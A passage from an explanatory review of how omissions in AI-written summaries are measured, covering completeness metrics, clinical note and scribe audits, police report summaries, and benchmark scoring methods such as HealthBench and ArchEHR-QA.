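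These are averages over thousands of answers, and importance labels were less useful for judging individual answers. On questions with a single answer, a rule that flagged any response missing a vital nugget caught 68% of the responses that had lost their key fact, but it also flagged 54% of the originals. On open-ended questions, it flagged 91% of the responses that had lost their key fact and 87% of the originals. The nuggets came from documents about the topic, so even a good answer often lacked one that GPT-4o had labeled vital.

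The edits also removed more than the key fact. Single-answer responses shrank from about 22 statements to 17, so part of the drop in recall came from other missing details. Because GPT-4o wrote the answers, edited them, labeled the nuggets and did the scoring, its mistakes could affect every step.

Wanner and colleagues leave open how much more a vital fact should count than a minor one. MED-OMIT's weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 are reasonable but arbitrary, and using different weights could change which of two systems ranks higher. Counting critical omissions separately avoids part of this problem, because evaluators don't have to decide how many minor facts make up for a missing warning.

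### Three ways to check for a fact

Once the list exists, a program still has to recognize when an answer states a listed fact in different words. Dejl and colleagues compared three ways to measure an answer's completeness against a set of texts.

- The inference method splits the answer and the texts into single statements. A language model rates how relevant each statement from the texts is to the question, from 1 to 5, and the method drops those below 3.5. It counts a remaining statement as covered if something in the answer implies it.
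- The question method has a model write questions about the content, answer them from the texts and from the output, and compare the results. For the warfarin note, one question might be "May the patient take aspirin?" The note and Summary B give the answer no, Summary C gives yes, and Summary A gives none.
- The end-to-end method gives a model the question, the texts and the answer in one prompt and asks it to list the covered and missing facts.

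The inference method needs the most computation. With *r* statements in the answer and *c* in the texts, it makes 2*rc* + *c*(*c* − 1) comparisons. When *r* is 20 and *c* is 60, that is 5,940 comparisons. It also judges each pair of statements without the surrounding text, which can lead to mistakes.

Dejl and colleagues tested the methods on questions for which the texts gave conflicting answers. In one dataset, people had marked whether each response included information from both of two passages, only one, or neither, so the correct completeness score was 1, between 0 and 1, or 0, respectively. Averaged over two datasets, the best end-to-end version agreed with the labels 85% of the time and the best question version 81%, while the inference method did clearly worse.

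The question method's results varied less across the five models, with a standard deviation of 0.009 compared with 0.044 for the end-to-end method. The end-to-end method did best on short passages. On longer texts, the question method was significantly better with three of the five models.

The good end-to-end result for a single prompt doesn't show that one prompt is enough for a medical record. Noticing that an answer ignores one of two passages is much easier than noticing that a note lacks one fact out of 38. This difference may explain why judges who were asked an open question missed most omissions in the clinical-note study.

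The methods also give different scores to the same answers. On 500 questions from Reddit, the most complete model scored 0.83 with the end-to-end method and 0.71 with the question method. The question method's score is probably lower because it divides the content into more facts. A developer can compare completeness scores only if the same method produced them.

### Changing the source instead

COVERAGE-TRACE, by Karkehabadi and colleagues, checks for a fact without looking for it in the summary. It changes the fact in the source and measures whether the summary becomes less likely. For a summary of *T* tokens:

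shift = (1/*T*) × the sum, over all *T* tokens, of log(probability given the original source) − log(probability given the changed source)

If we change "aspirin" to "ibuprofen" in the warfarin note, a language model should assign a much lower probability to Summary B, which includes the aspirin ban. The probability of Summary A should hardly change, because it doesn't mention the ban. A small shift therefore suggests that a summary omits the changed fact.

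Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained a chosen fact and the other left it out. They changed each fact in one to three ways and averaged the shifts. Across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the AUC for detecting the omission ranged from 0.764 to 0.825. The best method that compared only the summary with the fact reached 0.640.

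The method depends on changing the relevant part of the source. When the researchers used changes meant for other facts, the AUC fell close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. But the method is also sensitive to wording. Replacing a phrase with a synonym doesn't change the fact, but it can lower the probability of a summary that copied the phrase. After the researchers subtracted the average effect of such rewording, the AUC was only 0.591 to 0.624. Omissions would probably be harder to detect in a heavily paraphrased summary, because it shares less wording with the source.

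COVERAGE-TRACE requires access to the model's token probabilities, and someone must still choose which facts to change. For now, it is better used as a second check on a few critical facts than as a replacement for a direct check.

### Questions with no fixed list

Some questions have many good answers. For example, two answers about which dishes use a certain ingredient can name completely different dishes and both be complete. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta with 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. A typical question asks what a dish is, what goes into it and how to prepare it.

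Each question in GAMUT has a rubric of about 15 yes-or-no checks. For 86% of the questions, the rubric contains at least one open set, a list from which an answer needs to mention only some items. For example, a check might require at least two of seven listed dishes. Each listed dish the answer names also earns a little extra credit, and dishes not on the list don't affect the score. F1@K also sets a target number of facts, but any true statement counts toward it, while GAMUT counts only relevant ones. If the order of steps matters, as in a recipe, another check covers the order.

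The checks fall into three levels of importance, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An LLM judge decides whether the answer meets each check (*M*), partially meets it (*P*), misses it (*S*) or contradicts it (*C*). The score for each level is:

score = (*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*)/(*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*)

An answer that meets six checks and misses four scores 0.60. If it contradicts those four instead, it scores −0.14. The formula thus penalizes a false statement more than an omission, as most readers would.

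Chen and colleagues tested 14 models. Some of the results, in percent, were:

| Model | Score | Checks missed | Checks contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 29.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 38.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 68.3 | 8.3 |

Every model missed far more checks than it contradicted. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the fewest but missed more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so counting only false statements would have reversed their ranking. Some omissions occurred because the models didn't recognize the object in the photograph. When the question named the object, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7.

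Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and the checks. Human annotators revised them, but the lists may still favor facts that a Gemini model tends to mention. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge produced the same ranking, which suggests that Gemini was not biased toward its own answers when judging. Both judges used the same lists, so the matching rankings don't rule out a bias in the lists.

Even with GAMUT's weights, a high score can hide a critical omission. An answer that fails one of six checks at the highest level and passes all the others scores 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.90. If the failed check were the ban on aspirin, a developer who saw only the score would think the answer was safe to use.

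## How often summaries omit critical facts in medicine and policing

Published omission rates for AI summaries run from about 3% to 95%, partly because researchers divide the number of omissions by different totals. Suppose a system writes 100 notes, each from a consultation of 100 sentences. Twenty notes each leave out one important sentence, and five others each contain one false statement. The omission rate is 20% if researchers divide by the number of notes, 0.2% if they divide by the number of sentences spoken, and 80% if they divide by the number of errors.

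### Summaries of patient records

Doctors who tried AI summaries of patients' charts complained about missing facts far more often than invented ones. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports comments from ten physicians at UC San Diego Health on a tool built into the hospital's record system. The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023. Two reviewers sorted the comments on 147 summaries by topic and counted 71 instances of praise, 46 complaints about missing information and five about hallucinations. One summary left out that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes it covered.

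These counts are not error rates, because the physicians commented on whatever struck them and nobody checked every summary against the chart. The categories also overlap. When one summary left out a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, for which she had recently changed medication, the reviewers filed the comment under bias. Another 27 comments concerned technical limits, mainly the tool's cap of 8,192 tokens for input and output together, which in one case left room for only two notes. Newer models accept far more text, so this problem should now be rarer. Kahl and colleagues also suspect that some omissions occurred because the tool used the same prompt for emergency and family doctors, who need different facts.

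Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had two models from 2023 turn doctors' notes from each of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco into a discharge summary. The notes had a median length of about 800 words. Two emergency medicine residents compared each summary with the note. The residents judged for themselves which missing facts were relevant, and they counted contradictions of the note as inaccuracies rather than hallucinations.

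| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 370 | 235 |
| Summaries with an omission | 50% | 47% |
| Summaries with a hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| Summaries with an inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| Summaries without any error | 10% | 33% |

GPT-4 made far fewer false statements than GPT-3.5 but left out relevant facts almost as often. GPT-4's summaries were shorter, which left less room for facts, but GPT-3.5 omitted facts from half of its summaries despite using 135 more words.

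Most of GPT-4's omissions were minor. An emergency physician scored the potential harm of each error from 0 to 7, and omissions averaged 0.67, compared with 0.42 for hallucinations. Although 47% of the summaries had an omission, only 2% had one that reached 4, the level for potential permanent harm. There were two such omissions. One was the activation of the hospital's emergency stroke response, and the other was a measurement of the pressure inside a patient's eye. The highest-scoring error, at 6, was a hallucination. The summary gave a probable stroke as the cause of a patient's vertigo, when the diagnosis was migraine.

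That error occurred because the researchers had blacked out some words in the notes to protect privacy, and GPT-4 filled in the blanks. Such errors accounted for 15 of its 48 hallucinations. On intact notes, hallucinations would probably have been less common, and the difference between them and omissions larger.

### Notes drafted from consultations

Counting by sentence produces much smaller numbers. In a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues, 50 doctors checked notes that language models had written from consultation transcripts. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences. Some of the study's researchers had ties to a company that sells such tools.

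The study's 450 notes averaged about 29 sentences each, so a hallucination rate of 1.47% means about 0.42 hallucinated sentences per note. If these errors were spread randomly, about 35% of notes would contain at least one, which is not far below the 42% that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-4. An omission rate of 3.45% means that three or four sentences are missing from a consultation of 100 sentences. The two rates can't be compared directly because the first is a share of note sentences and the second is a share of transcript sentences. A transcript usually has more sentences than the note, so omissions probably outnumbered hallucinations by more than the ratio of 3.45 to 1.47.

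Audits of AI scribes have mostly reported omissions as a share of all errors. Fox and colleagues list several:

- In an audit by Biro and colleagues (2025), doctors in training read scripted consultations to two commercial products. Reviewers found 127 errors, and omissions made up 83% of them for one product and 54% for the other.
- Anderson and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated consultations to five products. Omissions made up 76% of the errors.
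- Kernberg and colleagues (2024) gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4 instead of testing a commercial scribe. Omissions made up 86% of the errors.

These shares show which kind of error is most common but not how often notes are incomplete. A scribe whose only error in 1,000 notes was an omission would have an omission share of 100%. A pilot by Taylor and colleagues (2026) comes closer to measuring how often notes are incomplete. Physicians reviewed 356 AI-drafted notes of their own consultations and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. They used their own judgment of what mattered and may have missed some omissions.

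### The census of three scribes

Fox and colleagues, who also ran the test of AI judges on pairs of clinical notes, put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes in the summer of 2026. Fifty-seven were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 were American clinic visits, and the researchers had written the other 40. One scribe wrote each note in two formats, bringing the total to 565 notes.

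Claude Opus 5 searched each note 12 times for errors and proposed 5,898 in total that it rated important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then checked each proposed error against the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could reasonably justify doing so. A third model resolved disagreements. This left 618 verified findings. Several searches often found the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that the findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

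At least one verified failure appeared in 177 notes (31.3%). The scribes had no access to patient records, which in a real clinic might have supplied the patient's name, sex and visit date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%.

Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings, less than wrong statements (33.5%) or additions (29.3%), and affected 15.4% of the notes. The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription without the allergy status. One scribe repeatedly left out the diagnosis. For example, a doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave the resulting advice without naming the illness. All 53 findings of a missing diagnosis came from this scribe and occurred across both of its note formats,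 so the cause may lie in how the company designed its notes.

The census seems to contradict the earlier audits, in which omissions made up most errors. The strict review is one likely reason. A reviewer looking for grounds to reject an error can often argue that a missing detail wasn't important enough to record, but an invented physical examination is harder to excuse. Fox and colleagues think the census probably undercounts omissions. Its figure of 15.4% of notes is close to the 18% in Taylor's pilot, but the two studies differ so much that this could be a coincidence.

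### Answers to patients' questions

In *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on rectal prolapse, a condition in which the rectum slips out of its normal position. In July 2026, they put 15 questions based on common Google searches to the free versions of ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used clinical guidelines to write a checklist of key facts for each question, and two specialists then scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

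The specialists rated 69 of the 75 answers fully accurate and found no potentially harmful advice. Median completeness was 91.7%. But six answers had a critical omission, which the study defines as missing information that could affect a diagnosis, a treatment decision or how soon a patient seeks care. Only ten of the questions had critical safety information on their checklists, so the omission rate is 6 of the 50 answers to those questions, or 12%.

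With 50 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 24%, so the study can't show which chatbot is safest. It also recorded only the first answer to each question, and a patient who asked a follow-up might have received the missing warning. All five chatbots had a median overall quality rating of 4 out of 5, so that rating alone would have given little sign of the problem.

### How clinicians' own notes compare

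A model's omission rate is of little help in deciding whether to use it unless we know how often people omit the same kinds of facts. Fox and colleagues had to reject 98 clinician-written notes as a standard for their test of AI judges. The notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies each in a British collection and 7.1 in an American one. In the British collection, 56% of the discrepancies of all grades were missing facts. Counting discrepancies this way is a demanding standard for a concise note, but the results show that a model's note can lack many facts from a consultation and still be no worse than the doctor's.

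Direct comparisons of human and AI notes have had mixed results. Fox and colleagues describe one by Reddy and colleagues (2026), in which 30 raters compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 people on five standard cases without knowing who had written them. The human notes scored higher on every quality measured. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* also found that physicians' notes scored higher than the model's, but the difference in completeness was small (4.16 and 4.00 out of 5). The gaps were wider for patient safety (4.50 and 4.06) and readability (4.64 and 4.00), so here the model's notes trailed more in style than in content. Despite the similar averages for completeness, the model's notes received 2 out of 5 in 8% of ratings, compared with 2% for the physicians' notes.

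*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in newborn intensive care. It compared AI-written and clinician-written discharge summaries for 401 admissions to an Indian hospital. On a 72-item checklist, the AI summaries scored 0.91 for completeness and the clinicians' summaries scored 0.67. A system that works through a record section by section may well be more thorough than a busy doctor, but this study is weak evidence for that. GPT-4o-mini wrote the AI summaries and also graded both sets. The researchers revised its prompts 15 times in response to omissions, while the clinicians received no such feedback.

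### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Studies that use the same denominator may still set different thresholds for what counts as an error. To measure the effect, Fox and colleagues reviewed about a fifth of the census notes again with the same model and evidence, changing only the instruction to the reviewer. The reviewer confirmed 9.3% of the proposed errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of these notes contained a failure.

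Asking doctors didn't settle which standard is right. One physician, a co-author, upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also judged as genuine all 13 errors in their samples that the strict review had rejected. Either the strict review discards many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker flags.

Studies also differ in what information the model received. In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, Ganzinger, Kunz and colleagues (2025) had models write discharge summaries for surgical patients in Heidelberg from structured data such as laboratory values and dates. In a sample of ten cases, only 54% of the text in the physicians' summaries had a counterpart in those data. A reviewer who used the physicians' summaries as the standard would have counted facts the model never received as omissions.

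Differences in model age make studies even harder to compare. The fall from 47% of summaries in Williams's study to 15.4% of notes in the census is weak evidence of progress between 2023 and 2026, because the census used different source material and its reviewers were told to reject doubtful cases. Comparisons within a single study, such as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are more reliable because the source texts and reviewers stay the same.

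Hallucination rates have the same problem. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also describes a review of 30 studies, only one of which analyzed the risks to patients.

### A crash video without the crash

Police reports are often the only official record of an incident, and they influence decisions from pretrial detention to plea bargains, as Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*. Some American police forces now use language models to draft these reports from body-camera audio. An omission could therefore affect a criminal case long after memories of the incident have faded.

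With such uses in mind, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested how well AI systems summarize a simple video. They used two almost identical animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and walks over to the driver. The junction has a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign in the other. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarized each clip five times. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the prompt asked for a factual and neutral summary of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts.

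Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the details that the researchers considered central. Lack of space can't be the reason, since 300 words is ample for a 25-second clip. The researchers also found at least one critical inaccuracy in 65% of the summaries, and 60% added things that weren't in the clip, such as extra vehicles. One summary stated that the pedestrian had not entered the road.

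Only one of the 20 summaries mentioned the collision, so each model missed it at least nine times out of ten. The newer and larger ChatGPT-5.5 was not much better, if at all, than the lightweight Gemini model. But the clips show essentially the same event and the prompt never changed, so the summaries are closer to one test repeated than to 20 separate tests, and the result doesn't mean that AI systems miss 95% of crashes.

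The omission rate for video summaries also differs from the rates for medical text. A model summarizing a written report only has to recognize that the words "the car hit the pedestrian" matter, while a model summarizing a video first has to recognize the collision. If it doesn't, the summary omits the collision because of a perception error, not a poor choice of content. Asking the models directly whether the car had hit anyone would help separate these explanations.

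Models have trouble perceiving what happens in real footage. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* describes research in which models failed in one out of four cases to identify basic details, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun. Olga Russakovsky, who led the work, attributes these failures to training on clear, staged video, whereas body-camera footage is dark and shaky.

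Tools that draft police reports from audio alone avoid this difficulty, but they can miss silent events that nobody mentions. If an officer draws a gun and nobody says so, the recording may contain no trace of it. The draft can then include everything in the recording and still omit the most important fact, unless the officer adds it from memory.

### What a wrong summary does to memory

Relying on the officer's memory assumes that reading the draft doesn't change that memory. Sim and colleagues tested this with 331 people, 328 of whom passed the attention checks. Each participant watched one of two clips, then read a summary of it 24 to 48 hours later and answered 12 two-choice questions. The critical question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign.

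Among participants whose summary matched the clip, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong sign, which is slightly worse than guessing. Of the participants, 96.6% correctly remembered whether the clip took place by day or by night, so they had not simply forgotten it.

The researchers created the misleading summaries on purpose. They took AI-written summaries and replaced the sentences about details that differed between the clips with AI-written sentences describing the other clip. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a false detail in a summary can change what witnesses report. It is weaker evidence that witnesses lost their original memory, because people who never noticed the sign may just have repeated what they read.

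The experiment did not test omissions. Nobody read an otherwise accurate summary that left out the sign, and nobody had to say whether the car had hit the pedestrian after reading a summary that left out the collision. A missing fact might do less damage than a false one, since it gives the reader nothing to replace the memory with. But it might also make an event seem less important or keep an officer from mentioning it. To test this, researchers would need to add a group whose summary omits the critical detail and compare its answers with those of people who read no summary.

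## Testing a system where a missing fact can cause harm

Before a hospital relies on AI-written summaries, or a regulator approves them, it needs more from the developer than an average score. It should ask:

- Who will read the output, and will they also read the source?
- Which facts are critical for those readers, and who decided?
- How many test outputs needed a critical fact, and how many left one out?
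- Who or what looked for omissions, and what share does that method find?
- How many warnings about missing facts will staff receive, and how many will be false?
- Has the developer repeated the test since last changing the model or the prompt?

### Averages and critical omissions

Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions. Every answer needs ten key facts, one of them critical, and each system leaves out 50 of the 1,000 facts.

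| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor facts missing | 50 | 30 |
| Critical facts missing | 0 | 20 |
| Completeness | 95% | 95% |
| Answers with a critical omission | 0% | 20% |

One in five of System 2's answers could lead to harm, but its completeness score is the same as System 1's. Its answers may also be just as fluent.

Giving critical facts more weight separates the two systems but doesn't solve the problem. If a critical fact counts ten times as much as a minor one, the maximum is 1,900 points. System 1 loses 50 points and scores 97.4%, while System 2 loses 230 and scores 87.9%. But a system that left out five critical facts and nothing else would also lose 50 points and tie with System 1. Critical omissions therefore need a separate count, which neither good prose nor a high average can offset.

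Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, show that a high similarity score does not guarantee safe output. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model to write discharge instructions for patients. With a detailed prompt, its average BERTScore was 87%, which they took as a sign of clinical reliability. Two physicians then split 40 of the outputs between them and rated 16 safe as written, 22 safe with minor changes and two unsafe.

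In another case, a doctor had replaced a patient's atenolol with metoprolol. The model's instructions mentioned the new drug but not that the patient should stop taking the old one. Both drugs slow the heart, so taking them together can be dangerous.

BERTScore ranked the two versions of the model correctly. The version trained with a 21-word prompt scored 79%, and the physicians rated 34 of its 40 outputs unsafe. But the ranking doesn't show whether patients can safely follow the instructions, which is what a hospital needs to know.

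Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, tested three models on five difficult clinical scenarios. Clinicians wrote 184 criteria for the answers and weighted each from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). The table gives the percentage of criteria that each model met, excluding the only criterion weighted 2.

| Weight | Number of criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
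|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3 | 34.1 | 45.5 |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8 | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| 5 | 108 | 32.4 | 32.4 | 41.7 |

All three models met every criterion for style, but none connected one patient's kidney injury to the combination of a painkiller, a diuretic and a blood-pressure drug.

Ismail and colleagues slightly overstate the results when they call them an inversion of clinical priority, because the models met critical criteria about as often as criteria with weights of 3 and 4. The contrast depends on ten trivial criteria. The researchers also kept only scenarios on which the three models averaged below 60%, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary questions. One scenario, about a pregnant woman with asthma and pre-eclampsia, accounted for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that no model met. Without it, all three models failed the same 22 of the remaining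 70. Some of these failures were errors of judgment rather than omissions.

### How many answers to test

Finding no critical omissions in a test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each answer independently has a probability *p* of a critical omission, the chance of finding none in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

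| Answers tested, with no critical omissions | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 47 | 6.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 1% of summaries had a critical omission, a hospital producing 1,000 summaries a day would produce about ten with critical omissions. Finding none in 300 test summaries would not rule out this rate, and finding one would raise the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6%.

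Only answers that need a critical fact count towards *n*. If a third of the test questions call for a warning, 300 answers provide only 100 chances to leave one out. Asking the same question ten times doesn't replace testing ten different cases. The test cases also have to resemble the hospital's own, since a good result on short clinic visits is weak evidence of how the system will perform on month-long admissions.

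The formula assumes that the checker finds every omission. If it finds only a share *s*, the upper bound rises to roughly 3/(*ns*). The best single-call judge in the clinical-note study flagged 59% of notes with critical omissions. If a judge with that detection rate found nothing in 300 notes, the true omission rate could be as high as 1.7%. If the reviewers caught a quarter to a third of omissions, as physicians did with AI-drafted messages, the bound would be 3–4%.

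Many medical evaluations are much smaller than this. ArchEHR-QA, a competition on questions about hospital records, has 47 cases in its 2026 test set for writing answers, according to *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026). Two of Alqahtani's 40 outputs were unsafe, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 15%.

### The cost of false alarms

A hospital can also run a checker on every summary and send warnings to staff. Suppose 20 of 1,000 notes have a critical omission. At the rates measured for the single-call judge, the checker would flag 12 of those 20 and about 61 of the 980 complete notes. Staff would have to check about 73 warnings to find 12 omissions, and would still miss eight. At two minutes per warning, this would take almost two and a half hours.

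Staff who find that five out of six warnings are false may start to ignore them all. The problem grows as the summaries improve, because when omissions are rarer, a larger share of the same checker's warnings are false.

When DeLucia and colleagues tested AI judges on answers to patients' questions, 50–81% of the false alarms were about missing information that wasn't essential. Limiting warnings to a short list of critical facts should therefore remove many false alarms. A warning that specifies the missing fact is also much quicker to check than one that only marks the summary as incomplete.

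### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well models respond in 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the responses. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that the completeness criteria check whether a response includes all essential and relevant information, and that even an accurate answer may be inadequate if it lacks key steps, risks or next actions. Criteria are worth different numbers of points, and a response can lose points for harmful content. But the points are added into one total, so a response that omits a warning can offset the loss with points from other criteria.

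In a Japanese adaptation, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), 442 of the 1,021 criteria concern completeness. Most of the severe penalties (8 to 10 points) also fall on completeness criteria. The top commercial models incurred 34–42 severe penalties, compared with 74–95 for smaller open models and Japanese ones. A buyer could learn more from the number of severe penalties than from the total score.

OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, which uses conversations between clinicians and models. At least three physicians reviewed each example (OpenMFM, *HealthBench Professional*, 2026). OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 outperformed doctors on this benchmark (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). A higher overall score doesn't show that the model left out fewer critical facts than the doctors did.

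Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, tried to stop answers from earning credit for scattered minor points. Their benchmark has 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. An answer that meets *s* criteria scores:

max(0, *s* − 9)/21

An answer that meets nine of the 30 criteria scores zero, and one that meets all 30 scores 1. The minimum is ten because physicians' own answers met ten on average. Eleven models met 39.6–52.1% of the criteria on average but scored only 17.8–32.9% under this formula. They did better on general criteria, such as clear communication and disclaimers (60.2%), than on the medical content of each case (38.8%).

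The minimum penalizes thin answers but offers little protection against a single critical omission. An answer that lacks only the most important warning still scores 20/21, or 95%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how serious each error is.

### Capping the score

In *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) review existing tests and recommend that benchmarks limit the score of any answer with a critical omission. They also recommend scoring completeness and correctness separately, because an answer can cover the right topics and still be wrong. In one benchmark they review, models covered over two-thirds of the items on experts' checklists, but the best model's overall F1 score was only 33.4%.

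*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives an answer 2 out of 5 for completeness if it omits one critical component, such as a contraindication or a diagnosis that a doctor must not miss, however many minor points it covers. An answer that omits several critical components gets 1.

Both of these are proposals. *MedConsultBench* (2026) already caps a model's total score after a serious safety violation, but the violations it lists are dangerous prescriptions, so a model that prescribed safely but did not warn the patient about aspirin might not trigger the cap.

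A simpler option is to keep the average and list the critical failures beside it, as *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) does. Readers can then decide how many failures they will accept, and nobody has to choose the size of the cap.

### Essential sentences in ArchEHR-QA

Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, built the data for ArchEHR-QA by pairing real questions from a health forum with similar hospital records. Annotators labeled each sentence in the record "essential" if the answer must use it, "supplementary" if it helps but isn't necessary, or "not relevant". Systems have to answer in at most 75 words and cite the sentences they use.

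Half of the original score depends on how well the cited sentences match the essential ones, and half on how closely the answer resembles a clinician's, as measured by BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and similar metrics. A fluent answer worded like the clinician's could therefore make up for points lost to missing evidence. The best of three open models, Llama 4, had a citation F1 of 51.8%, and its answers cited only 47.6% of the essential sentences.

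A citation also doesn't prove that the answer contains the fact. Soni and Demner-Fushman found answers that cited the right sentence but didn't convey its content accurately. The 2026 competition scores the choice of evidence as a separate task, and *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) lists only similarity and content-overlap metrics for the written answers. None of these metrics measures whether an answer contains each essential fact.

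An average record excerpt has 6.6 essential sentences, but not all of them are critical. The score treats them alike, whether they name a drug to avoid or give the date of an operation. The annotators also had trouble deciding which sentences were essential. When clinicians reviewed the first set of labels, they changed 23% of them, most often from "essential" to "supplementary".

### Templates filled with source sentences

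Some systems give up fluency on purpose and copy their evidence from the source. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, built one in three steps:

1. A language model picks the relevant sentences from the record.
2. The model writes a template for the answer, such as an opening line followed by blanks.
3. A program fills the blanks with the selected sentences, word for word.

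The model cannot invent anything in the copied sentences, although it can make mistakes in the template. Choosing which sentences to copy was harder. The system found 56.8% of the essential sentences, compared with 21.9% for the organizers' baseline, and fewer than half of the sentences it selected were essential.

One relative wanted to know why surgeons had performed an emergency operation on his father. The system correctly copied two sentences about a ruptured aneurysm in the aorta, the body's main artery. It also copied a third sentence that the annotators had labeled "not relevant", about how well the wound was healing.

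The 75-word limit caused another problem. At the average sentence length in these records, 6.6 essential sentences would take about 98 words. When an answer was too long, the model rewrote it, so exact wording was no longer guaranteed. In the aneurysm answer, the model shortened the sentence about the wound to "See also: |8|". That did no harm here, but if sentence 8 had been a warning, the reader would have seen only its number, and a score based on citations would still have counted the warning as used.

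Kovács and colleagues also trained a smaller model to pick sentences. On the 20 development cases, it found 91% of the relevant sentences, compared with 73% for the larger model, but it also picked more irrelevant ones. They submitted the larger model's answers because its results were better balanced. The two systems' overall scores in the competition were almost identical (42.0% and 41.9%), but a hospital worried about omissions might prefer the smaller model. Shields-Menard, Reimers and colleagues (2025), in *UTSA-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, also found that choosing the right sentences was critical to answer quality, and that an 8-billion-parameter model did it better than a 70-billion-parameter one.

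### Constrained quotation for aircraft maintenance

Mechanics have to follow approved manuals exactly, so even a good paraphrase can be unacceptable. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for such settings, developed at the University of Toulouse and Airbus Protect. The model writes freely until it produces an opening bracket. The program then sets the probability of every token to zero unless the token continues an exact passage from the source or closes the bracket. Once the bracket is closed, the model writes freely again.

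They compared this method with simply prompting models to put quotations in brackets. On 1,420 questions about aeronautics and space, the results in percent were:

| Model | Quotations that were exact: prompted | Constrained | Correct answer among the quotations: prompted | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 | 100.0 | 86.8 | 86.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 76.3 | 98.3 | 83.3 | 80.4 |
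| Qwen3 4B | 95.8 | 100.0 | 88.5 | 88.5 |

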